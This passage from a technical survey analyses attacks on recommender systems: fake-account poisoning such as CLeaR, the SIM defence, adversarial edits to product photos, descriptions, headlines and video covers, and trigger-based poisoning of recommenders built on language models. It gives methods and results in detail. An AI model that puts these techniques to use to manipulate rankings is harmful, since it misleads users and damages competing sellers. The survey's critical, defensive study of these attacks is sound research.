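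Pushing embeddings apart counteracts a side effect of BPR. Popular items are the chosen item in far more of BPR's comparisons, so training draws users towards them, and LightGCN's averaging makes neighbours even more alike. In Yu and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, LightGCN's users clustered around the popular items, with few near the unpopular ones, while the contrastive models spread users and items more evenly.

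### What a flatter spectrum means

Singular values measure this kind of crowding. They are computed from a table of all the embeddings, with one row per node. For any direction, we can measure how far each row extends from the origin along it, square those distances and add them up. The first singular value is the square root of this sum in the direction where the sum is largest. Each later singular value is the same quantity for the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The full list is called the spectrum.

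Suppose three nodes are at (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1). The singular values are √3 (about 1.73) and 1. If one of the three moves to (0, 1), both values become √2 (about 1.41). The spectrum is now flat because two nodes lie in each direction.

In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) decomposed the table of every user's score for every item and found that the leading direction almost exactly matched the items' popularity. The cosine similarity was at least 0.98 for matrix factorisation, LightGCN and XSimGCL on three datasets. The first singular value therefore sets the size of the bonus that popular items receive with most users. When it was large relative to the others, popular items took up more of the recommendations. On data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions but took over 99.7%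 of the places in lists made by matrix factorisation, leaving less than 0.3% for the rest.

Shrinking the popularity bonus lowers the cut-off scores that a target item has to beat. Suppose a popular item at the bottom of a user's list scores 2.0 for popularity and 0.5 for matching the user's taste, for a total of 2.5. After some fake purchases, an unpopular target scores 0.1 for popularity and 1.5 for taste, so it loses with a total of 1.6. If popularity counts half as much, the target wins, 1.55 to 1.50.

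### The proposition and its limits

Wang and colleagues tried to show mathematically that contrastive training flattens the spectrum of the embeddings. If the two views have singular values $\sigma_j'$ and $\sigma_j''$ and there are *N* nodes, their proposition states that

$$L_{\text{con}} < N \max_j \sigma_j'\sigma_j'' - \sum_j \sigma_j'\sigma_j'' + N \ln N$$

The proof sets $\tau$ to 1 and assumes that the two views are closely aligned and share the same singular vectors (the directions to which the singular values correspond). It then treats minimising the loss as equivalent to minimising the right-hand side, which would reduce the largest singular value and raise the others.

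That step doesn't follow, because a quantity can fall while an upper bound on it stays the same or rises. This bound is also very loose. With perfectly aligned views, the squared singular values add up to *N*, so the largest square is at least *N* divided by the number of dimensions. The Douban data have 39,652 users and items, and the 2023 experiments used 64 dimensions, so the bound is at least 629 per node, while the loss itself cannot exceed 10.6.

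A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. For embeddings of length 1, the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values equals the sum of the squared similarities between all nodes, counting each node with itself and each pair in both directions. In the example above, this sum falls from 10 to 8 when the third node moves. Because the squared singular values add up to *N*, the sum of fourth powers is lowest when all the singular values are equal. Turning the embeddings of similar nodes towards right angles lowers this sum, so it tends to flatten the spectrum. The measured spectra are consistent with this, falling steeply after the first few values for LightGCN and more gradually for the contrastive models.

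But a flat spectrum does not guarantee that unpopular items are near users. If two users are at (1, 0) and two unpopular items are at (0, 1), the spectrum is flat, yet both items score zero with both users. The contrastive loss also does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings, which still affect the scores. Wang and colleagues' evidence that unpopular items move closer to users comes from two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together but which can badly distort larger distances. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether contrastive training helps attackers.

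### CLeaR: spreading embeddings and raising the target

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called CLeaR to exploit the effect. It uses two-level optimisation to spread all the embeddings further and move the target items up users' lists.

For the first goal, CLeaR takes a new random vector $v$ each round and computes $v' = Z^\top Z v$, where $Z$ is the table of embeddings. This stretches $v$ most along the leading direction. For example, with three nodes at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). The attack then tries to reduce the part of the embeddings that lies along $v'$. This avoids calculating the singular values in every round, which would be slow and numerically unstable.

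For the second goal, it compares each target's score with the user's cut-off score $c_u$ and tries to increase

$$\sum_{u,t} g(u \cdot t - c_u), \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0 \\ e^x - 1 & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

As printed, this formula is an odd choice for maximising the hit ratio. Raising the target's score by a small amount counts fully for a user who already sees the target but only 0.14 times as much for a user whose cut-off is 2 points away. The attack would therefore put much of its effort into users it has already reached. (The algorithm in the 2025 follow-up paper also minimises the combined objective, which would push the targets down. The 2023 version maximises it.)

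CLeaR alternates between the two levels. It trains the recommender on the genuine data and the current fake profiles, then calculates how the embeddings should change to serve both goals. It keeps the targets in each fake account's profile and chooses as fillers the items whose embeddings are now closest to the account's own. It then retrains the recommender on the new profiles. The main version is white-box. On Douban, Wang and colleagues found that this version gave the targets a hit ratio of 1.00% against XSimGCL, compared with 0.82% when the attacker used LightGCN as a surrogate.

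They also tested the two goals separately. Adding the spreading goal to the ranking goal helped in all eight combinations of model and dataset, raising XSimGCL's hit ratio on Douban from 0.64% to 1.00%. Spreading alone did worse than random fake profiles in three of the eight cases, including this one, where it reached 0.35% compared with 0.59% for random profiles.

The follow-up paper, *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), reported smaller effects. With ten unpopular targets on Douban, XSimGCL's HR@50 was 0.26% under random profiles and 0.36% under CLeaR. Douban has 2,831 genuine users, so CLeaR reached about ten of them with 28 fake accounts, compared with about seven for random profiles. These are probably averages for each target, since some ranking scores in the 2023 results would be impossible if a hit meant seeing any of the ten. The follow-up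 used larger embeddings and one more layer than the 2023 experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

### Are contrastive models easier to attack?

The 2023 paper provides the strongest evidence that contrastive training makes unpopular items easier to promote. With random fake profiles, all four contrastive models showed the target items to more users than LightGCN did on all four datasets. The gap was sometimes tiny. On MovieLens, for example, SGL showed them to 0.21% of users and LightGCN to 0.20%. On Yelp, even CLeaR's best result with some 317 fake accounts was 0.026% of 31,668 users, or about eight people.

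Two later papers included CLeaR in their comparisons. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the CLeaR papers. The other paper is by Xie and colleagues, a separate group whose work on surrogates came up earlier. The table shows hit ratios for unpopular targets, with 1% fake users in every attack.

| Test | Model | No attack | Random profiles | CLeaR |
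|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2023), Douban, top 50 | LightGCN | – | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| | XSimGCL (contrastive) | 0.01% | 0.59% | 1.00% |
| Qiao and colleagues, Douban, top 50 | LightGCN | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.26% |
| | SimGCL (contrastive) | 0.01% | 1.08% | 0.48% |
| | LightCCF (contrastive) | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Qiao and colleagues, small MovieLens dataset, top 50 | LightGCN | 1.01% | 1.70% | 1.75% |
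| | SimGCL (contrastive) | 2.90% | 3.68% | 3.66% |
| | LightCCF (contrastive) | 3.43% | 3.46% | 3.63% |
| Xie and colleagues, larger MovieLens dataset, top 20 | LightGCN | 0.46% | – | 0.76% |
| | SGL (contrastive) | 0.35% | – | 0.67% |

On Douban, random profiles reached 12 times as many users with SimGCL as with LightGCN, which fits the argument well. But LightCCF, also a contrastive model, was harder to attack than LightGCN on the same data. On the small MovieLens dataset, both contrastive models did give unpopular items more exposure, showing the targets to about three times as many people as LightGCN before any attack. Random profiles then added only 0.78 percentage points for SimGCL and 0.03 for LightCCF, compared with 0.69 for LightGCN. Hit ratios measured only after an attack would therefore make both models look much more vulnerable than LightGCN.

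In the test by Xie and colleagues, CLeaR added almost the same amount for SGL (0.32 percentage points) as for LightGCN (0.30). They prepared the fake profiles on WRMF, which is not contrastive, so the attack may have lost any advantage it gains by working directly on a contrastive model. Qiao and colleagues gave their attack models only a quarter of the data, which may help explain why CLeaR did worse than random profiles against SimGCL on Douban.

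These results suggest that some contrastive models are easier to attack on some datasets, but they don't show that contrastive training generally makes models easier to attack. A convincing test would be to attack the same model trained with and without the contrastive loss and compare how much exposure the promoted items gain.

### SIM: suppressing items that do not fit

The 2025 paper also proposes a defence, SIM, which looks for suspicious items instead of suspicious accounts. It assumes that fake accounts tie a target item to an unnatural mix of users, leaving the item's embedding in an unusual position. After each round of training, SIM finds the main singular directions of the item embeddings and rebuilds each item's embedding using only those directions. For example, if (1, 0) is the only main direction, an item at (3, 0.2) becomes (3, 0), an error of 0.2, while an item at (1, 2) becomes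 (1, 0), an error of 2. SIM flags items whose error exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

In the next round, the method finds the users most similar to each flagged item and adds a penalty on that similarity to the training loss, which pushes the item away from the users most likely to see it. It does not delete the flagged items. Wang and colleagues expect the method to suit contrastive models because many normal items also have large errors when one direction dominates.

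The results for XSimGCL were as follows, with approximate numbers of genuine users in brackets.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | Random profiles | CLeaR | CLeaR with SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douban | 28 | 0.26% (7) | 0.36% (10) | 0% (0) |
| Gowalla | 187 | 0.11% (21) | 0.15% (28) | 0.03% (6) |
| Epinions | 468 | 1.34% (626) | 1.64% (768) | 1.44% (674) |

Recall rose slightly on all three datasets. But SIM reduced the targets' exposure by only about an eighth on Epinions, a product-review site where the average user has rated between six and seven items. Wang and colleagues suggest that with so little data, separating an item from its closest users also breaks genuine connections. The Epinions attack is also hard to interpret because the paper limits each fake account to the average number of interactions, which is too few to include all ten targets, even without fillers.

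Another experiment indicates that the problem on Epinions is suppressing the targets rather than finding them. When the researchers deleted every flagged item, all ten targets disappeared from each of the three datasets, so the detector must have flagged them all. Recall fell by 6% on Epinions and 12% on Douban because the detector had also flagged many legitimate items. Suppressing 500 randomly chosen unpopular items lowered the hit ratio on Epinions from 1.64% to 1.53%, which is about half of SIM's total reduction.

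Choosing the threshold would be harder for a platform, which would not know which items were targets. Wang and colleagues did know, so they could see how each setting affected the hit ratio. A high threshold misses targets, and on Epinions a very low one reduced accuracy substantially. Harm to legitimate unpopular items may also not show up in overall recall, because these items account for few of the choices that recall measures.

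Wang and colleagues tested SIM against six attacks, none of them designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about SIM could add a third goal to CLeaR that keeps the target's reconstruction error below the threshold. This might weaken the promotion, but no experiment shows by how much. Defences for node classifiers looked much weaker once researchers designed attacks to evade them, so SIM's zero on Douban may not hold against such attacks either. An attacker might also use SIM to harm a competitor by having fake accounts buy the competitor's item until SIM flags it and pushes it away from its real customers.

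## Editing an item's image, title or description

A seller can change an item's embedding by editing its listing, because many recommenders calculate part of the embedding from the item's image and text. This requires no fake accounts, which change the embedding through the platform's training data. The edit takes effect as soon as the system processes the new listing, even if the model is never retrained.

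### How a listing becomes an embedding

Platforms use content mainly to cope with cold items, such as a new book that has a cover and a description but no buyers yet. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way of using a picture. The system passes it through an image classifier, a neural network already trained to name the objects in photographs. It ignores the name and uses the numbers from the layer just before the output as the picture's feature vector. With the paper's ResNet classifier, this vector contains 2,048 numbers.

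The recommender leaves the classifier as it is and learns a matrix $E$ that turns the feature vector $f$ into a short visual embedding. VBPR, the visual version of BPR, adds a second term to the usual score:

$$\hat{y} = u \cdot t + w \cdot Ef$$

Here $u$ and $t$ are the ordinary embeddings of the user and the item, and $w$ is a second user embedding that reflects visual taste. Systems handle text in much the same way, using a language model to turn the description into a list of numbers. For cold items, some systems drop the first term and calculate the whole embedding from content, using a small network called a content tower.

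The seller controls only $f$, and the users' cut-offs stay fixed. If the bookshop's scores had included a visual term, a new cover that added 0.11 would have raised T's score for Ana from 0.66 to 0.77, above her cut-off of 0.76. But the seller can't choose any embedding they like, because a real picture or text has to produce it.

### Early attacks on pixels

The first attacks changed pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. *TAaMR* (2020), by Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, tried to make the classifier put a product photo in a different category. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes two attacks that Liu and Larson published in 2021. One raises the target item's predicted score for all users, and the other moves its photo's features closer to those of an item many people already see.

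Cohen and colleagues showed that a seller could do this knowing only the item's position in a list. The seller makes a few dozen slightly different copies of the photo, uploads each one and notes the item's rank for one account. The image classifier is public, so the seller can run it privately to find each copy's feature vector. The attack converts a rank $r$ in a catalogue of $N$ items into an estimated score of $1 - r/N$. This assumes that scores are evenly spaced, which is inaccurate over a whole list but reasonable over the small range that such similar copies cover. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the signs of the final result.

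Suppose there are 1,000 items, each feature vector has two numbers, and the target is in 500th place. One copy raises the first feature by 0.01 and moves the item to 490th, so its estimated score rises by 0.01. Another copy raises the second feature by 0.01 and moves the item to 530th, so its estimated score falls by 0.03. Dividing each change in score by the change in the feature gives slopes of 1 and −3, so the seller needs a photo with more of the first feature and less of the second.

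The chain rule then converts these slopes into a slope for each colour value $p_k$ in the photo:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_k} = \sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_j}\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial p_k}$$

Here $f_j$ is the *j*-th feature. The first factor in each product comes from the ranks and the second from the public classifier. Each step changes each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the process then repeats. Cohen and colleagues stopped after 20 steps because noise then began to show, mostly in white backgrounds.

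In practice, each copy changes all 2,048 features at once. With 32 copies, the attack has 32 equations for 2,048 unknown slopes, so it takes the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Using 2,048 copies gives a unique solution, but that version did not promote the items at all, apparently because it overfitted to those copies.

The main test used 100 random user-item pairs from each of two Amazon datasets and edited each item's photo to target the user paired with it. The results for VBPR were as follows.

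| What the attacker can see | Clothing, top 20 | Electronics, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 91% | 60% |
| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| The complete ranking | 53% | 27% |
| Only the top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The electronics result is notable because pictures improved that recommender's accuracy by only 2%. Oddly, the attack worked better there when the attacker saw less of the ranking. But each attempt took 640 uploads. Even the top 1% of the clothing catalogue is about 4,550 items, far more than a shop is likely to display.

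Reaching many people with one photo was much harder. Cohen and colleagues created 200 accounts, each with one random purchase, to read rankings rather than to influence training. They first altered the photo to raise the item's score for each account in turn, but this failed because raising the score for one account lowered it for many others. They then ranked the accounts by their score for the item and altered the photo for the account a quarter of the way down, recalculating the order before every step. With only the top 1% of each ranking visible, the photo reached about 1.6% of users, or some 2,000 people in the clothing dataset.

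They also tried replacing an item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category. The altered items rose thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top 20.

### Rewriting the description

Most sellers can also edit text. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, fine-tuned a language model to write descriptions that rank well. Their method, ATR, first trains the model on the catalogue's descriptions so that it learns how people write about such products. A second phase adds a rank-promotion loss:

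$$L_{\text{promo}} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i} \max\{\,m_u - s_{ui} + \lambda_1,\; 0\,\}$$

The sums cover samples of users and target items, $s_{ui}$ is the target's score, $m_u$ is the user's highest score for any item, and $\lambda_1$ is a small margin. This loss compares the target's score with the user's highest score, whereas the 2021 poisoning loss compared it with the user's cut-off. In the earlier example, an attack using this loss would keep raising T's score with Eli until it was above 3, although 2 was enough to enter the list.

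Training on the promotion loss alone could produce descriptions that just repeat "best" and "popular". ATR therefore minimises $L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{promo}}$, where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual training loss of a language model and is low when the model predicts real descriptions well. The promotion loss affects the words only indirectly. It adjusts the model so that the model's own embedding of a description would score well, and the attack relies on the text the model then writes scoring well too. In the tests, a different encoder processed that text, so a low loss did not guarantee a better rank.

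In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate recommender to reproduce the real one's scores. In a variant that needs fewer resources, the attacker shows a larger language model a few of ATR's rewrites and asks for more in the same style.

Oh and colleagues rewrote 1% of the descriptions in an Amazon book dataset and measured the effect on four recommenders.

| Recommender | Average rank: original | White-box | Black-box | Share of top-20 places: original | White-box | Black-box |
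|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 366 | 385 | 10.9% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| UniSRec | 552 | 395 | 457 | 8.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
| FDSA | 550 | 515 | 540 | 9.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| AMR | 549 | 497 | 529 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.2% |

FDSA and AMR held up better, possibly because FDSA relies mostly on item IDs and AMR was trained on deliberately disturbed features. AMR's results also show that an item's average rank can improve without the item gaining exposure.

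The starting figures suggest that the test was easier than it looks. In a catalogue of 10,000 books, randomly chosen targets should have an average rank near 5,000 and fill about 1% of the places, but these started near 550 and filled about 9% to 11%. Those figures would both make sense if each ranking covered only about 1,100 books, about 100 of them targets. A full catalogue would have roughly nine times as many competitors. The last three columns also count all the targets together, so they don't show what one seller could achieve with one book.

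Part of the gain came simply from rewriting the text. On an Amazon electronics dataset, descriptions that GPT-4 rewrote without any information about rankings raised the target items' share of places in HybridMF's top-20 lists from 7% to 26%. White-box ATR raised it to 65%. For books, the GPT-4 rewrites raised the share only from 10.9% to 12.3% and made the average rank worse.

To test realism, five people each compared 20 sets of descriptions and picked the most realistic in each. They chose ATR's version 32 times and one by GPT-2, an older language model, nine times. The other 59 choices presumably went to the original. ATR tended to add phrases such as "best romance books". The variant with the larger model wrote more fluently but often described something else, and in one case it mistook a book's author for its main character. Oh and colleagues argue that such errors matter little to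 an attacker who wants to promote an item, although a seller would still have to deal with buyers who received the wrong book.

*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (2024) applies rewriting to recommenders that have no item IDs and so depend even more on content. It uses language-model agents to imitate the descriptions of popular items. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024) rewrites titles to attack recommenders that use a language model to rank items.

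### Later tests of text rewriting

Later results have been weaker. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues told a language model to change at most 10% of a film description's tokens and keep the meaning close to the original. It could add emotional words, borrow phrases from popular films, or do both. They ran a small test on MovieLens of the stage that picks candidates by comparing embeddings. Combining the two edits improved the target films' average rank from 31.5 to 25.2 with OpenAI's embedding model, but worsened it from 21.0 to 32.2 with Sentence Transformers, an open-source family of encoders.

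Edits meant to demote popular films instead improved their average rank at this stage in all six combinations of edit and model, although the paper concludes that the demotion attack worked. The films may have moved simply because their text changed, regardless of what the new words meant.

News headlines leave less room for editing. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacks news recommenders by learning which headline rewrites work. One language model rewrites each headline in various styles, sentiments and personas, and the attack pairs better versions with worse ones based on the recommender's response. A second model trains on these pairs and then rewrites new headlines without further feedback.

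In *PACT*, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) retested LANCE and ATR on three news recommenders. They rewrote 300 headlines in a catalogue of 42,416 articles and ranked the whole catalogue for 50,000 users. These recommenders compute a user's embedding from the headlines the user has read, so rewriting a headline also changed the embeddings of users who had already read that article. The table gives the results for the undefended models NAML, NRMS and LSTUR, in that order.

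| Attack | User–article pairs in which the rank improved | Average places gained | Rewritten articles per top-50 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model for a more engaging headline | 50%, 51%, 51% | −98, 196, −384 | 0.124, 0.395, 0.202 |
| ATR | 56%, 56%, 52% | 1,215, 1,789, 672 | 0.120, 0.337, 0.164 |
| LANCE | 57%, 61%, 57% | 1,444, 2,275, 959 | 0.134, 0.315, 0.150 |

A plain request for a better headline did little better than chance. LANCE clearly improved ranks, but by at most about 5% of the catalogue on average. If every article appeared equally often, the 300 targets would together fill an average of 0.35 places in each top-50 list. With LANCE, they filled fewer than that on all three models. On NRMS and LSTUR, LANCE also put fewer targets in the top 50 than the plain request did, despite much larger gains in average rank.

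### When the picture and the text favour different users

A seller who can edit both the picture and the text might expect the two effects to add up. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, argue that they partly work against each other because different users determine the best change to each. Their attack maximises the average of $\sigma(y_{ui} - y_{uK})$ over users, where $y_{ui}$ is the target's score and $y_{uK}$ is the cut-off score. For each user, they calculate the gradient $g_u^m$ of this objective, which is the direction in which changing the embedding of type $m$ (image or text) helps most with that user. The attack follows the total of these gradients, $G^m$. A user's contribution to it is

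$$c_u^m = \cos(g_u^m, G^m)\,\frac{\lVert g_u^m \rVert}{\sum_{v} \lVert g_v^m \rVert}$$

The first factor is high when the user's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the total, and the second is high when that gradient is large compared with other users' gradients. The contributions add up to 1 only if all users' gradients point in the same direction.

Take two users, Ida and Jon, whose scores for the target are both 6 points below their cut-offs. Suppose the gradients of their scores are constant, and each edit can have a length of at most 1.

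| | Ida | Jon | Total | Ida's contribution | Jon's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Text | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The image edit is (0.8, 0.6), which adds 3.2 points to Ida's score and 1.8 to Jon's. The text edit is (0.6, 0.8), which adds 1.8 points to Ida's score and 3.2 to Jon's. Together, the edits raise each score by 5 points, which is not enough to put the item in either list. If both edits favoured Ida, Ida's score would rise by 7 points and the item would enter only Ida's list.

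Xian and colleagues looked for this conflict in three Amazon datasets and two recommenders, VBPR and the graph model MMGCN. For each of 100 unpopular items, they listed the users who contributed most to the image gradient and those who contributed most to the text gradient. The average Jaccard overlap between the two groups ranged from 0.262 to 0.575. If the groups are equal in size, roughly 42% to 73% of the users in one were also in the other, which is a larger overlap than Xian and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the same users rarely dominate both.

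The attack worked better when it optimised for either group alone than when it optimised for everyone. This fits their explanation, but concentrating on the most responsive users could help even without a conflict, as Cohen and colleagues had found with images alone.

A more direct test adds a term that rewards alignment between the image and text gradients. In the stronger of two attacks on VBPR, this raised the hit ratio for baby products from 4.11% to 4.14%. Across all the undefended models, it never added more than 0.1 percentage points. Either the conflict barely weakens the attack or this term does not resolve it. The second explanation is plausible because the image and text embeddings come from different encoders. Their coordinates have no shared meaning, so two gradients can line up numerically and still favour different users.

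Without the extra term, the baby products had started at 0.67%, so the attacks raised the number of users with the average target in their top 50 from about 130 to about 800. However, Xian and colleagues changed the embeddings directly, by up to 10% of their length, with full knowledge of the model. This suited their purpose of training a more resistant recommender, UAT-MC, but a seller would still need to find a photo and a description that produce those embeddings.

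### REAP: captions, stickers and hashtags

*Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents REAP, an attack based on edits that short-video creators already make. REAP changes a new video's cover and title, but not the video itself, to try to promote it to a group of users who are interested in something else, such as a cooking video to people who watch gaming.

An edit can combine up to five operations:

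- a caption of two to five words on the cover, in a chosen position, size and colour
- a sticker cut from a cover that is popular with the target group
- a shift in the cover's colours towards those of such a cover
- a crop
- three hashtags added to the title

A language model generates about 280 candidate captions for each group, based on the titles of videos popular with that group. The hashtags are the group's most distinctive keywords.

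Platforms compress and resize what people upload, so the attack tests each edit after simulated processing. The simulation applies H.264 video compression at a random quality, rescales the picture, crops it half the time and saves it as a JPEG. If $\rho(u, i)$ is the rank of video $i$ for user $u$ as a percentage of the catalogue, the gain from edit $a$ is

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\rho(u, i) - \rho(u, T(a(i)))\big]$$

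where $T$ is one random run of the processing and the averages cover the target group and many such runs. A gain of 10 means that the video passed a tenth of the catalogue.

The search uses 200 trials, each averaged over 500 users and four runs of the processing. The first 120 trials try random combinations of operations. REAP keeps the best combination and uses the remaining trials to adjust its positions, sizes and colours with CMA-ES, a method that repeatedly samples variations around the best settings found so far. This second stage added only about three points. Wang and colleagues then measured the gain on 1,000 other users from the same group, with new runs of the processing.

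To test whether any gain came from the words attracting the intended audience, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole search with random words from video titles in place of the chosen captions and hashtags. They also measured how much REAP's edits raised the videos among users outside the target groups. They attacked 300 new videos from MicroLens-100K, a dataset of 19,738 videos, promoting each to three groups. The recommenders used either CLIP or SigLIP, two public models that encode both pictures and text, and the hybrid recommender also used IDs for older videos.

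| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP's gain, in percentile points | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Gain with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| REAP's gain among other users | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Target users with the video in their top 500 | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

With SigLIP, the average video passed about 6,300 others, but random words achieved 80% of that gain, so most of the effect was general. Choosing words to suit the audience added only 6.3 points. That figure may not cleanly separate the audience-specific effect from the general one, because the random-word search could still use stickers and colours from the target group's popular covers. The videos also gained among other users, which is independent evidence that the effect was mostly general.

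Random words worked, but not simply because any caption helps. When creators repeated their own title on the cover, the video fell by 8.5 points among the people who had commented on it. Both searches, however, made 200 attempts to find an edit that the model overrated.

The increase in reach is large, but a top 500 covers 2.5% of this catalogue. If all videos appeared equally often, each would be in 2.5% of the lists, so the edited videos went from below that level to about six times it. A real platform would usually pass such a long list to a second model that picks the few videos to show, which the experiment didn't include. Wang and colleagues also don't report reach for the random words, so we don't know how much of the increase random words would also have produced.

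REAP's search uses exact rankings for 500 users, which a real creator could rarely see. But edits chosen on a surrogate still gained 24.0 points on the real model without querying it. When the recommender also used frames from the video, the gain with SigLIP was 29.2 points, and on a second dataset it was 31.6. A test with different keywords and fonts gave a smaller gain of 18.5 points and a reach of 4.7%, so the effect's size depends on the available edits or on how thoroughly the attack searches them. No one checked whether viewers would find the edited covers odd. Wang and colleagues' remedy, Evidence-First Ranking, scores new videos mainly from the footage.

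### What re-encoding means for the pixel attacks

Wang and colleagues also ran a pixel attack with full knowledge of the SigLIP model, on 60 videos with two target groups each. The altered videos were in the top 500 for 91.5% of target users before the simulated processing and 0.6% after it, which is lower than the 1.5% for unedited videos in the main test.

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018), which studied image classifiers, offers a likely reason why compression weakens attacks that alter pixels. Compression discards the fine detail that these attacks depend on. A caption covering a tenth of the cover's height survives compression.

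Cohen and colleagues did not test whether their attack still works when the platform re-encodes uploaded photos with compression. Compression could remove the finished changes. It could also interfere with the search for them, because the seller calculates features from the photo before uploading it, while the platform calculates them from the compressed copy. If compression removes the tiny differences between the trial photos, the seller can no longer tell from their ranks which features to change.

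The older hit ratios are therefore best read as results for a system that uses the uploaded file unchanged, and they don't show what a seller could achieve on a platform that compresses images heavily. Milder compression, such as a shop might use for product photos, could leave more of the effect intact. An attacker could also optimise the pixels over many simulated compressions, as REAP does with its captions, but the changes might be large enough to see.

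## Attacks on recommenders built on language models

Most of the attacks described so far try to manipulate a dot product between two embeddings. Recommenders built on language models replace the dot product in one of three ways. Some evaluate items one at a time based on their text, some rank a list of candidates together in a single prompt, and some generate the next item's code piece by piece. The way to raise a target item's rank depends on the design.

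### Judging one item at a time

Some recommenders score each item separately. The prompt contains a list of products the user has rated highly, the name of one more product, and the question of whether the user would enjoy it. The item's score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "Yes". TALLRec and CoLLM, two of the four recommenders attacked in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, work this way.

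The target still enters a user's list when its score exceeds the cut-off, and editing its title doesn't change its competitors' scores, because the model scores each item in a separate prompt. But the score is no longer linear in anything the seller can change. Replacing a word may raise the score for some users and lower it for others. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, so they have to try edits and keep the ones that help.

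The most effective method in the 2024 study, TextFooler, replaced three or four words per title with near-synonyms after about 85 to 105 queries. It raised the share of users' top-50 lists that included the average target item from 0.28% to 1.55% for sports goods and from 0.46% to 2.84% for beauty products. Adding words such as "best" and "amazing" lowered exposure in both categories. Fake accounts made almost no difference, which is consistent with a recommender that relies on titles.

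These exposure figures all come from Recformer, the only one of the four that could rank a whole catalogue, and it still compares text embeddings. For the other three, the researchers measured the average predicted chance that a user would choose the target item, which does not show whether the item enters anyone's list.

Prompting a language model about every item for every user would take too long, so a platform would normally use a faster model, often one that uses dot products, to pick a shortlist first. An item that misses the shortlist gains nothing from a title that would make the language model rank it higher.

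### Writing an item's code

A generative recommender outputs the IDs of items to recommend instead of scoring a list of candidates. Each item has a semantic ID, a short code derived from its content. An encoder turns the item's title, description or images into an embedding, and the system finds the closest entry in a table of standard vectors. It subtracts that entry from the embedding, finds the closest match to the remainder in another table, and usually repeats this step once more. The numbers of the chosen entries form the code, so items with similar content tend to have codes that start the same way.

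A language model then reads the codes in the user's history and predicts the next code one number at a time. For a target *t* with code $(c_1, c_2, c_3)$ and a history *H*, the probability is

$$p(t \mid H) = p(c_1 \mid H)\; p(c_2 \mid H, c_1)\; p(c_3 \mid H, c_1, c_2)$$

This product replaces the dot product. The system uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial codes after each step and extends those, so it doesn't calculate the product for every item.

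Suppose the bookshop uses codes of two numbers and keeps two partial codes. For a new customer who owns none of the books, the model gives these probabilities.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Probability of the first number | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the second, given the first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
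| Product | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

T is the second most probable book, but the customer sees P and Q because the search kept only codes starting with 1 or 2 after the first step, and T's code starts with 3. If poisoning raises the probability of starting with 3 to 0.31 and lowers that of starting with 2 to 0.24, T stays in the search after the first step and finishes ahead of P. A target has to stay in the search at every step, so a small change at the right step can move it from off the list to first place.

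### AlignPoison: linking a popular item to the target

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) uses fake histories to attack recommenders built on language models. The attacker picks an unpopular target item and a trigger from the 20 most popular items. Each fake history contains some ordinary items, then the trigger, then the target, so the model learns to follow the trigger with the target. The trigger is already popular, whereas IndirectAD's fake accounts also had to promote theirs.

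A preliminary test compared random histories that ended in the target with similar histories that had the trigger just before the target. Fake histories made up 1% of the training data. The table also gives the results of the full attack.

| Rise in how often the target is in the top 10, in percentage points | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, target | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
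| Amazon industrial supplies | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

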